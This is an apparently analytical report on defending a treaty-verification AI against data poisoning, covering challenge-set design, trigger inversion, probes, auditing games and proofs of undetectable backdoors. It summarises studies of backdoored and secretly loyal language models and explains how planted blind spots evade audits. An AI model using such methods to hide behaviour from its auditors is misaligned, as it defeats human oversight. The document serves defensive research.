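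Wang and Feizi tested this by having models sort about 192,000 news headlines, spanning 71 months, into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models voting, a sizeable share of the answers were provably safe from any attack that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier. A second guarantee covered attacks that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months, whenever they began. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54 per cent of the time, and the vote was only slightly less accurate.

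This would protect the verifier from a hacker or a disloyal official who had access for a limited time, or from a state that was honest for years before it began to cheat. It would offer little protection if A has sent false examples since the first update. The vote may also miss new designs, even if every example is honest. If A began building river-cooled data centres three years ago, six of the nine models were trained without any examples of them. Old data also reduced accuracy in the headline test, where a model trained on the latest month sorted 59 per cent of world news correctly and one trained on the latest year sorted only 26 per cent.

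### Reopening old verdicts

If the verifier has had a blind spot for five years, its clean reports from those years are in doubt. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional company that discovers its coding system has been compromised for nine months. Nobody can tell the safe code from the poisoned code, so everything the system helped write becomes suspect. A and B could limit the damage by logging the verifier's version, its score and a hash of the evidence for every verdict. They would then know which reports came from a compromised version and could run the repaired verifier on the same evidence.

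Suppose the verifier cleared 200,000 sites in those five years, and the repaired version raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of innocent sites. Rechecking every site would produce about 2,000 false alarms. If the parties know the blind spot covers river-cooled sites, they could recheck only the 4,000 cleared sites near a river and would have about 40 false alarms to investigate.

If the verifier used yearly voting, arrival dates could narrow the search further. Wang and Feizi point out that their calculation also works on data that may already be poisoned, so the parties could determine how long an attack must have lasted to change a given verdict. If A's false examples all arrived within two years, any verdict that only a longer attack could have changed would stand. This holds only if the parties have found A's earliest and latest false examples.

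All this requires the old evidence to survive, and privacy rules may prevent that. For example, the AI auditor that Forethought proposes would delete a party's data after reporting. As a compromise, A could keep its power records encrypted while the shared log stores their hashes. If the parties reopened a case, A would have to produce a file that matched the hash. A could claim to have lost the file, so the agreement should treat missing evidence as grounds for an inspection. But the inspectors might find nothing, because A could have moved its servers out years earlier.

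## How large must a held-back test set be to reveal a gap?

The challenge set is the parties' last chance to find a blind spot before an update goes into use. Finding it then is much better than reopening old verdicts years later. A blind spot shows up only if the set contains enough sites of the right kind, so a large set helps less than one might expect.

### Secret cases, fixed in advance

Both parties would first submit their training examples and enter them in the shared log. Each would then write its challenge cases in secret and publish a hash of every case, covering the image, the power records and the right answer. They would train the new version only after publishing these hashes. A computer that both sides guard would then check the cases against their hashes and run the model on them.

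This order protects both sides. B writes its cases after seeing A's examples, so it can aim them at anything odd, such as a surprising number of waterworks on rivers. A's examples are already in the log, so A can't change them in reply. B also can't wait for the new model, look for cases it happens to get wrong, and use those to block an update it dislikes. Each hash should cover a long random number as well as the case. A may well have the same satellite images as B, so without that number it could hash every likely case about its own sites and see which hashes matched B's.

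The parties should score each side's cases separately, or A could add thousands of easy ones to improve the average.

The old version of the verifier would take the same test. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls a case a negative flip if the old version got it right and the new one gets it wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applies the same measure to language models and suggests that developers could count flips on a collection of critical cases. Counting flips also makes the test harder to abuse. A state that prefers the old version might submit cases that are impossible to detect, such as a data centre under a mountain. Both versions would miss those, so they would not count against the update.

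Comparing the versions case by case is also more sensitive than comparing their totals. Suppose the old version misses 150 of 3,000 data centres and the new one misses 180. If the parties tested each version on a different 3,000, the difference would be only 1.7 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. But if they tested both on the same 3,000, and the new version missed 35 that the old one caught while catching 5 that the old one missed, chance would produce such a lopsided split less than once in a million times. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, recommend paired comparisons for the same reason for ranking entries in machine-learning competitions.

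Honest updates also cause flips, so B could not treat every flip as sabotage. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive versions of open language models. On one set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that its predecessor had solved. Those were new releases of whole models, and further training of a verifier would probably cause fewer flips. Flips also don't reveal a blind spot that the old version already had, so the parties would need a limit on total misses as well.

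### Why random tests are not enough

Suppose a blind spot covers a fraction p of the cases from which the parties draw their tests, and the new version misses all of it. A random test falls outside the blind spot with probability 1 − p, so n tests all fall outside it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To bring the chance of missing a blind spot below 5 per cent, a test set needs about 3/p randomly drawn cases, where p is the fraction of all cases that the blind spot covers. A blind spot that covers 0.1 per cent of cases therefore takes about 3,000 tests, and one that covers 0.4 per cent takes about 750.

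Even these figures are too optimistic, because they hold only if a single miss would reveal the blind spot. A verifier that normally misses 5 per cent of data centres would miss about 150 out of 3,000, give or take 12, and the blind spot would add only about three, raising the average miss rate from 5 per cent to 5.095 per cent. To detect that rise 95 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the parties would need about 570,000 tests.

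### Thirty tests of each kind

The parties can do far better if they sort the tests by kind of site and count the misses within each kind. Suppose they run 30 tests on river-cooled data centres and raise an alarm if there are five or more misses. If the usual miss rate is 5 per cent and A has raised it to 30 per cent for these sites, the alarm goes off 97 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent if A has done nothing.

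Covering 200 kinds of site in this way takes 6,000 tests and produces about three false alarms per update. The parties could retest each flagged kind with 30 new cases and reject the update only if any kind failed again. That would cut false rejections to about one in 20 updates, while still catching 94 per cent of blind spots like this one.

A could plant a weaker blind spot. If the verifier missed 15 per cent of river-cooled sites, one round of 30 tests would raise the alarm only about half the time. But A would gain very little, since the verifier would still have an 85 per cent chance of detecting each site. A blind spot strong enough to be useful is much easier to find. At the 74 per cent error rate that Jagielski and colleagues reached on their worst-hit cluster, ten tests with an alarm at three or more misses would catch it more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

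Test cases are hard to find because B knows of only 40 river-cooled sites. If it keeps 30 of them for testing, the training data will contain only 10 correctly labelled sites alongside A's 360 mislabelled ones. The model would then learn the false rule more thoroughly, but B would be almost certain to notice. B is probably better off this way, because it can reject the update and then use all 40 sites to train a replacement.

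### Knowing which kinds to test

All of this assumes that "river-cooled" is one of the 200 kinds. If B has never thought about cooling, its river-cooled cases will be scattered among other categories, where a few extra misses won't stand out.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained language models to encourage users to take extreme actions that would help one particular politician. The models did this in about 55 to 77 per cent of conversations in which a user with suitable extreme views brought up that politician, and otherwise behaved normally. Auditors who did not know the politician's name tried five methods on seven of these models, and none of the 3,150 replies revealed the loyalty. Telling them what kind of user triggered it did not help. Once they knew the name, they detected the loyalty in up to 17 per cent of replies, depending on the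 model and method, though many combinations still revealed nothing.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a wider range of planted behaviours. The study built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI investigator list up to ten suspected behaviours for each model. The list included the right behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time when the investigator used ordinary conversation alone, and 58 per cent when a second model generated a wide variety of prompts for it. The improvement came mainly from models that had learned their behaviour by reading descriptions of it. It largely disappeared for models that had learned from demonstrations and had also received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

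The investigator also tried records of 106 stock scenarios. Its overall score fell slightly, but it detected a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a preoccupation with animal welfare in 37, down from 60. Two test sets of similar quality can therefore have quite different gaps, which is a reason for the parties to write their cases independently.

Testers who guess which kind of request is affected can find a difference that an average would hide. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote insecure code for 19 per cent of ordinary requests, but for 27.2 per cent of requests that mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the researchers tried 121 sets of trigger words on 50 coding tasks, five times each,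 or 30,250 tests in all. If only one of the 121 sets had raised the rate by that much, the overall rate would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers found the difference because they suspected that politically sensitive subjects mattered. The rates alone do not show whether anybody planted the difference.

These are all language models with open-ended behaviour. A verifier should be easier to test in one respect, because each of its cases has a definite right answer. The tester doesn't have to judge whether a reply seems suspicious, but still has to think of the case.

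Comparing the old and new versions of the verifier can suggest kinds of site to test that nobody has listed. B can run both versions on every building in its satellite images, labelled or not, and study those whose verdict changed from "data centre" to "ordinary industry". If 300 out of 400 such buildings stand beside rivers, B has found a kind to test. Sheng and Lu found that some measures of how far an update shifts a model's answers help to predict flips even without labels, although no single measure worked for every task and update. Comparing versions finds only sites that the old version recognised, and A could escape it by preparing a blind spot for a design that it has hardly begun to build.

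No number of tests will reveal a backdoor if its secret trigger never appears in them. If the trigger is metal strips on a roof and none of the test buildings has them, p is 0. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review their replies. They tried ten ways of eliciting the behaviour without that trigger, collecting 100 replies each time, and could not tell these models from honest controls. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, planted a behaviour that appeared in at least 99.6 per cent of requests with the trigger but did not show up on 18 standard benchmarks.

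### Who can write cases about A's sites?

A could write the best cases about its own sites, but it has an incentive to write easy ones. B can safely use A's declared sites as test cases, since doing so reveals nothing, but A may choose not to declare any river-cooled sites. B therefore needs cases that do not depend on A's help.

B could get test images from a staged exercise by secretly converting one of its own data centres to river cooling, instead of building a river-cooled one jointly with A. If A knew about the building, A could add correctly labelled images of similar buildings to the training data it contributes, and the model would pass the test while still missing A's own sites.

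Thirty images of one building are not worth 30 tests, though, because the model tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. If r is the correlation between its verdicts on two images of the same building, m images are worth about

m/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent tests. With 30 images and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2 tests. B would learn much more from ten buildings with three images each, which are worth about 12 tests, but converting ten data centres would be expensive.

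B could test more cheaply with synthetic images, made by taking real images of its own data centres and changing features such as the cooling, roof or surroundings. Suppose it lists ten features that can each be present or absent, and sets each one at random in every image. Any particular pair of settings, such as river cooling with a striped roof, then appears in about a quarter of the images, so 120 images give about 30 tests of every pair. About 240 images would do the same for every combination of three. This would test for even a two-part trigger like the blue shirt with the bear, provided both parts were on B's list. But the verifier may react differently to artificial images than to real ones, so B would want to confirm any alarm with photographs.

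The parties could also hire a red team, a group that tries to cheat the verifier, and pay it for every data centre design that the new version misses. Its members would work with a copy of the model and both sides' training examples. They would not have to guess A's intentions, because any design that escapes the verifier is worth knowing about. *AuditBench* found more behaviours with more varied prompts, which is somewhat encouraging, but the gains depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. The team's members should come from outside both states, or at least work separately for each. Otherwise, A's engineers would learn which designs the verifier misses and could keep the best ones to themselves.

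### What repeated use gives away

A test set becomes less reliable each time somebody uses its results to prepare the next model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* with 20,000 made-up cases, half for training and half for testing. Each case had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no model could be expected to beat 50 per cent on new cases. An analyst picked out attributes that happened to match the labels in both halves, built a model from 500 of them, and tested it on the second half. It scored over 63 per cent there, but about 50 per cent on fresh cases.

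That analyst need not have meant any harm. Blum and Hardt showed that a dishonest competitor could inflate its results using only the scores it receives. The attacker submits random answers to a hidden test and combines the submissions that score slightly better than chance. After k submissions to a test with n cases, the combined answers' score overstates their true accuracy by an amount that grows as √(k/n).

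Both papers propose giving less feedback. Blum and Hardt's Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and the error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. Dwork and colleagues' Thresholdout compares a model's results on the training and test sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training result, which the analyst already knew. If they don't, it returns the test result with random noise, and it stops answering after a fixed number of disagreements. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that, under the Ladder, the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor holds. Seven states that could each test their own draft updates might therefore need about seven times as many cases as a single user. Allowing only one joint test per update would require fewer cases.

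A wants to know which blind spots the challenge set would miss, and may not care about a high score. Even a bare "pass" or "fail" gives it some information about those blind spots. Suppose a fresh set has a 3 per cent chance of letting a particular blind spot through. Dwork and colleagues proved that k bits of feedback can multiply such a chance by at most 2ᵏ. After five pass-or-fail verdicts, the limit is 32 times 3 per cent, or 96 per cent. The real risk may be much lower, but a limit that high offers almost no assurance.

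The parties can avoid most of this by retiring a set the first time it rejects an update. Until then, A sees only passes, so it could have planned the same sequence of updates before the first test, and the chance that any one update gets a blind spot through stays at 3 per cent. This is a strict version of another method in Dwork and colleagues' paper, which limits how many failures a test set may report. Retiring the set works only if A learns nothing except the verdict. A list of results for each kind of site would show A which kinds B had thought of.

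Replacing the whole set for every update is safer still, but it takes 6,000 new cases each time. The old cases can go into the next round of training. Needing this many new cases may be acceptable for common designs, but B would not have enough river-cooled sites for a second set, because the first would use 30 of its 40. The parties could reuse cases of rare designs for several updates and replace only the common ones, but reuse is most likely to matter for the rare designs.

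### What the cases reveal about B

B's cases also contain intelligence. If A saw 30 images of its own undeclared sites labelled "data centre", it would know which buildings B had identified and could guess how. An image from one of B's satellites would also show how much detail that satellite can record.

B can hide some of this by using only images from the jointly controlled satellite and mixing its 30 sites with 3,000 other riverside buildings. As long as the answers stayed sealed, A could see every image without learning which buildings B believed to be data centres. The guarded computer would compare the model's verdicts with those answers and report only whether the update had passed.

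Alternatively, B could run the test at home on its own copy of the new version and show A nothing. A would then have to take B's word that the update had failed, and might suspect B of blocking it for other reasons. As a compromise, B can reveal a few of the cases that the model got wrong, and A can use the hashes to confirm that B wrote them before the training. B would probably choose the cases it least needed to keep secret.

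Rejecting an update gives A information even if B reveals none of its test cases. A knows which blind spot it planted, so it would suspect that B knew about river-cooled sites and would probably build its next sites differently. B may therefore be tempted to let a compromised update pass and save its best cases for a more important occasion, as intelligence services do with their best sources.

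## Can the updated model itself be examined for a planted gap?

A challenge set can only find gaps that somebody thought to test for. But if A and B train the update together, B also has the finished model. Although nobody can read its weights like a program, B can calculate how any change in the input affects the output, record the numbers that pass between layers, and compare both with earlier versions.

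### Working back to the trigger

B wants to know whether some feature of a roof makes the verifier pass data centres, but doesn't know what that feature might be. It can take 100 thermal images of its own data centres and lay the same faint pattern over all of them. For each pixel of the pattern, it calculates whether a slightly warmer or colder value would push the model towards "ordinary industry". It adjusts the pattern slightly in that direction and repeats this until most of the 100 verdicts have changed. This method is called trigger inversion. A clean model should need a large or strong pattern. If A has planted the strips, a few narrow lines may be enough, and the finished pattern may resemble the strips.

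IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, tested such methods on a large scale in its TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion weights, and their tasks included classifying images, detecting objects and spotting malicious software. Research teams received some labelled models for practice and then submitted detection programs, which the testers ran on models the teams had never seen.

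The teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models, when the teams had many clean and poisoned models to compare, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion needed far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for today's largest language models because there are too many possible inputs and triggers. A verifier for thermal images would probably be closer to the smaller models on which the programme did better.

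False alarms were a problem throughout. Some detectors reacted to ordinary classification errors. Clean models had also learned shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones. Whether a trojan was planted would matter a great deal in judging A's intentions, but less in deciding whether to accept the update. If a certain roof pattern makes the verifier pass any data centre, B should reject the update even if nobody planted the fault.

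Detectors also tended to overfit to the practice models, and changes in settings such as the learning rate could make them less reliable. A and B would have an advantage here, because they use the same design and settings for every update. They could train several hundred practice verifiers with that design and those settings, half with planted blind spots, and tune their detectors on them. One TrojAI round on object-detection models used 486 models. The practice attacks might still differ from A's, so B should run several detectors that work in different ways. In TrojAI, combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from a single team.

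Detectors had mixed results on weaker backdoors. The testers scored each detector by the chance that it rates a poisoned model higher than a clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. When they ran detectors built for reliable backdoors on question-answering models whose backdoors were less reliable, the median score fell by less than 0.05. In a later round, four teams had perfect scores on 12 language models. On another set with weaker backdoors, scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

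Even a correctly reconstructed trigger may be hard to recognise. The second-best entry in a 2024 competition reconstructed triggers from an image network and used an image generator to make them clearer. The organisers then asked 100 people to identify each trigger from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92 per cent of the time and a fork 85 per cent, but a strawberry only 17 per cent. Four other triggers were textures, such as wood grain or elephant skin, applied to the whole picture. People identified these 12.5 per cent of the time on average, the same as guessing. B's analysts might recognise metal strips but could have more trouble with an unusual roof material.

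### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Trigger inversion is harder on text than on images, because a program can't change a word by a small amount as it can a pixel's colour. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce its training data.

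Their scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 different settings to get varied text. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, and do so more accurately than their clean ones. The scanner collects strings that keep recurring, cuts them into candidate triggers, and puts each candidate in front of some ordinary questions. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and different from the model's usual answer, and the model tends to draw little on the trigger when processing the words of the question. The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

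Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 47 poisoned models, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. The models had 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence after the trigger, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models.

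The search assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour, but the final step is less general because it used separate scores for repeated sentences and insecure code. The hit rates therefore apply only to behaviours those scores can measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the method works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other backdoors.

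The scanner did not need to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. If A's verifier responded as readily to inexact triggers, B might expose the backdoor with strips of the wrong width or number. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

The first step may also fail if the trigger is a subject rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose planted behaviour appeared when users seemed obsessed with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. The paper used a simpler sampling procedure than the scanner's and proposes a competing method, but its result suggests that some triggers seldom appear in freely generated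 text.

An image classifier can't write out its training data, but B doesn't need it to, because the shared log already contains every training example. B could look for features that are common in A's images and rare in everybody else's, add each one to images of its own data centres, and see which ones change the verdict. This would reveal the strips if B's program picked them out as a feature. Nobody seems to have tested such a search on a verifier.

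B also knows that the planted behaviour would be to answer "ordinary industry" for a data centre, but this may help less than one would hope. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues described searching for a backdoor's trigger when they already knew what the backdoor did. The triggers were meanings, such as the year being 2028, rather than fixed strings. The search succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

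### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a simple test of the numbers inside a network. The usual kind compares two groups of inputs. If m₁ is the average activity in one layer when the trigger is present and m₀ the average when it isn't, the probe gives a new input with activity a the score

(m₁ − m₀) · a.

A high score means the model is reacting as it does to the trigger. Reese and colleagues trained such probes on 40 poisoned language models. Using the best layer for each backdoor, they got an average score of 0.935 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The average was 0.998 when the planted response had always come immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later.

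To train these probes, the researchers needed examples with the trigger, which B doesn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier probes that scored above 0.99 on "sleeper agent" language models, some of which used generic pairs of contrasting statements without the trigger. The paper cautions that this result may not hold for other kinds of model or for a backdoor built to avoid a known probe. There is also reason to doubt that it would carry over to a thermal-image classifier such as A's verifier, which would only have learned a wrong answer. A language model has learned about deception from its training text, so generic statements might bring out something related to its planned misbehaviour.

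Most signs of a backdoor also appear only when the input contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that backdoored models concentrated abnormally on trigger words but processed clean text normally. *LLM Forensics* (2026) broke the internal activity of two language models into separate features, which distinguished triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. Some features detected the trigger without controlling the response, so switching off a suspicious feature might not disable the backdoor. When Reese and colleagues tried a similar method on a question-answering model, they couldn't show that it had isolated any feature of the backdoor.

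B could therefore keep monitoring the model after the update goes into use, when A's striped roofs start to appear in real images. Any building that triggered unusual activity inside the model would go to a human analyst. But the monitor could raise too many false alarms. If ten of 50,000 sites have striped roofs and the monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, analysts will have to examine about 500 ordinary sites along with the striped ones.

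### Comparing the model with one that A did not influence

In the simple verifier described earlier, B would only have to notice that w, the weight on roof strips, had risen from 0 to 4. Further training of a real network changes millions of weights at once, mostly for good reasons. But these changes are small compared with those from training a new model, and Reese and colleagues think this made some of their later models easier to analyse. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) argues that the weights can reveal the trigger. Its example is a small language model that agrees with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt starts with a particular short phrase.

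B could compare versions of the model trained with and without A's examples, from the same starting weights and settings. Any systematic difference between them would come from A's data, whereas differences from the previous version could also come from B's own examples. To rule out chance, B might train five of each and look for differences that appear in all 25 pairs. It could then study the buildings for which the models' internal activity differs most, even if the final verdict hasn't changed yet.

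A related method worked well in TrojAI when the teams had few models for comparison. They trained several "student" models to imitate the suspect model and then measured how the students differed from it. If the suspect had a backdoor, a statistical test could detect it from those differences.

Such comparisons can rank irrelevant texts alongside the relevant one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scored its 512 texts by their effect on internal activity. The one text about Harry Potter came second, between a five-digit number and a piece of arithmetic. An analyst who didn't already know that Harry Potter was the answer would have had to work out which of the three texts mattered.

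### One team plants, another hunts

Anthropic's auditing game tested people rather than a single tool. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the scoring systems that developers use to train such models. The model did this in many situations, without a secret trigger. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what the researchers had planted. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

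B would have the same access as the successful teams. But the test involved only one model and four teams, so the result doesn't show how often audits succeed or whether the weights helped more than the data. In the *AuditBench* experiments, tools for reading a model's internals sometimes helped the AI investigator, but it did best with the tool that only generated varied prompts, and even then it missed many of the planted behaviours.

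A public contest has since tried the game on much larger models. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, and gave contestants the complete weights. One approach that didn't quite work was to have an automated assistant try a wide range of prompts.

Forethought proposes a more systematic version. The hunters first keep their methods unchanged while the attackers get more and more help until they succeed. For example, the attackers might be allowed to insert more data, study the hunters' methods, or look at the weights midway through training. Then the attackers keep their method unchanged while the hunters improve theirs. A and B could use this exercise to find out which information they most need to keep from each other.

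The hunters should also receive clean models, and shouldn't know how many. Suppose a team flags 88 per cent of poisoned models and 5 per cent of clean ones. If half the models are poisoned, as in TrojAI, about 95 per cent of the models it flags are poisoned. If only one real update in 50 is poisoned, the figure falls to 26 per cent. A flag should therefore lead to more tests before any charge of cheating.

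### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

All these methods assume that a backdoor leaves some trace. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this isn't always so. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient program can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one much better than by guessing. An inspector with unlimited computing power might still be able to tell them apart.

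Their more general result covers inspectors who can only give the model inputs and read its answers. The attacker starts with an honest model h and adds a check for a digital signature, like the ones that cameras use to sign images. It treats one part of each input as a message m and another part as a possible signature s. The new model's answer is

the attacker's choice, if s is a valid signature of m,
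h(x), otherwise.

A tester without the private key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ, so even billions of tests wouldn't find one. Seeing one triggered input wouldn't help the tester create another.

A can't write a signature into an image from B's satellite. But A also supplies power records, and the last digits of a year's hourly readings would have plenty of room for one. Rounding the readings before they reach the model would destroy the signature. This result doesn't cover inspectors who could read the program, because they would notice the signature check.

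Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues have a narrower result for inspectors who have the weights, the architecture and all the training data. It applies to certain models whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Training adjusts only the layer that combines the first layer's outputs. The attacker draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a hidden pattern, which they can later use to change the model's answers. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient program can tell the two distributions apart. The attacker can follow the agreed training method exactly and needs to control only the random numbers.

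Training a modern image network adjusts all its layers, so this proof doesn't directly cover such networks. More importantly, both results assume the attacker builds the model or chooses its random numbers. They are a strong argument against starting from a model that A trained, accepting weight changes from A, or letting A pick the seed. They do not show that A could plant an undetectable backdoor by sending examples to a training run that both sides control, with a seed both sides helped choose.

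Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that backdoors planted through false labels can't have this kind of protection. The model has to learn the rule for recognising the trigger from the attacker's examples, so if it can learn the rule, a defender with as many similar examples can learn it the same way. Training can't install a rule that is too hard to learn without the key. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko tried two rules that depended on a secret key. For the easier rule, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, while for the harder one both stayed at chance.

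This is encouraging for B, but the defender in the proof knows which of its examples contain the trigger. B has all of A's examples in the log but doesn't know which ones contain it. Inspections that expose some false labels could help B begin to identify them. The proof also excludes images that the attacker has altered to suit a secret rule, and it covers working out the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists.

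### When detection is possible in principle

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, ask when a defender can recognise a trigger at the moment it appears. In their game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and changes the model's answer to it, and may also change the answers to a fraction ε of ordinary inputs. The defender then sees the changed model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

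With unlimited computing, the defender can win if ε is far below 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs to which models in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender can have the suspect model label many ordinary inputs and train a new model on those labels. If the backdoor is rare enough, the new model will learn the normal behaviour without it. If the two models then disagree on an input, that is a warning sign.

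For a network with ten million weights, d can be ten million or more, so B would need more ordinary images than it is likely to have. The defence might work with far fewer in practice, as the student models in TrojAI suggest. A defender with limited computing power can win whenever the class of models is easy to learn, and sometimes when it isn't. But for programs in general, Christiano and colleagues show that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who can scramble the model's code can prevent any efficient defence. Their guarantees also cover only triggers drawn from the same population as ordinary inputs, whereas A would choose roof strips because ordinary buildings don't have them.

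### Removing a backdoor without finding it

B doesn't need to find a backdoor if it can make the backdoor useless. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) adapt an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose the true answer f(x) is a linear function of the input. Then, for any r,

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

To avoid asking the model directly about x, which may contain a trigger, B picks r at random, asks about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If r is random enough, neither question looks like x, so the trigger disappears. If the model is wrong on 5 per cent of random questions, the subtraction gives a wrong answer at most 10 per cent of the time. B can repeat this with 15 different values of r and take the most common answer, which will be wrong less than once in 29,000 cases.

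The method works even if the backdoor is undetectable, and B doesn't need to see the weights. But the model has to be right on most random questions, and the function it is meant to compute must have a suitable mathematical form. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and some others with a simple structure. Identifying data centres from thermal images doesn't involve that kind of function. If B added two images together, it would learn nothing about either building from the model's answer.

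More general methods offer no such guarantee. Reese and colleagues tried retraining models, cutting out parts of them and training replacements, and some attempts made backdoors much less reliable. They concluded that complete removal is still an unsolved problem, since a defender can't be sure that nothing remains. These methods can also make a clean model less accurate. A and B would be safer rejecting a suspect update than trying to repair it.

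### Gaps without a trigger

Trigger inversion searches for a change that, when added to an image, would alter the verdict. A's river-cooled sites need no addition, because the model already gets them wrong. The model has learned a false rule about a kind of building the same way it learns true ones, so it has no separate reaction to a secret signal that a monitor could detect.

The auditing game is the most encouraging evidence here, since three teams found a behaviour that needed no trigger. But that behaviour was a general tendency with many consequences, whereas a blind spot for one design may affect nothing else. Banerjee and Aarne describe auditing methods in general as significantly underdeveloped.

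B could adapt trigger inversion to search for the smallest realistic change that makes the model miss a data centre it would otherwise recognise. The search could alter the roof, the surroundings or the cooling, but not individual pixels. If moving the heat from the roof to a river had a large effect, B would have found the gap without suspecting it beforehand. This would require an image generator that draws such changes accurately, and nobody seems to have tried it on a verifier.

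B might also find the gap by examining the model's earlier layers. If A's false labels mainly changed the last layers, the earlier ones might still respond to river-cooled data centres much as they do to other data centres. B could train a probe on the earlier layers to distinguish ordinary data centres from factories, run it on every site the verifier has cleared, and list those the probe classifies as data centres. B would not need to know about river cooling to do this. The method would fail if training had changed the earlier layers as well, or if river-cooled data centres looked so different that those layers had never responded to them in this way.

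If A created the gap by leaving its sites out of the training data, there is nothing planted in the model to find, because honest training on the same examples would have produced the same weights. B can still use the features in the model's later layers to measure how far each new site lies from all the training examples, and have the verifier answer "cannot judge" when the distance is too great. That won't help if those features are nearly the same for a river-cooled data centre as for a waterworks in the training data, because the distance will then be small.
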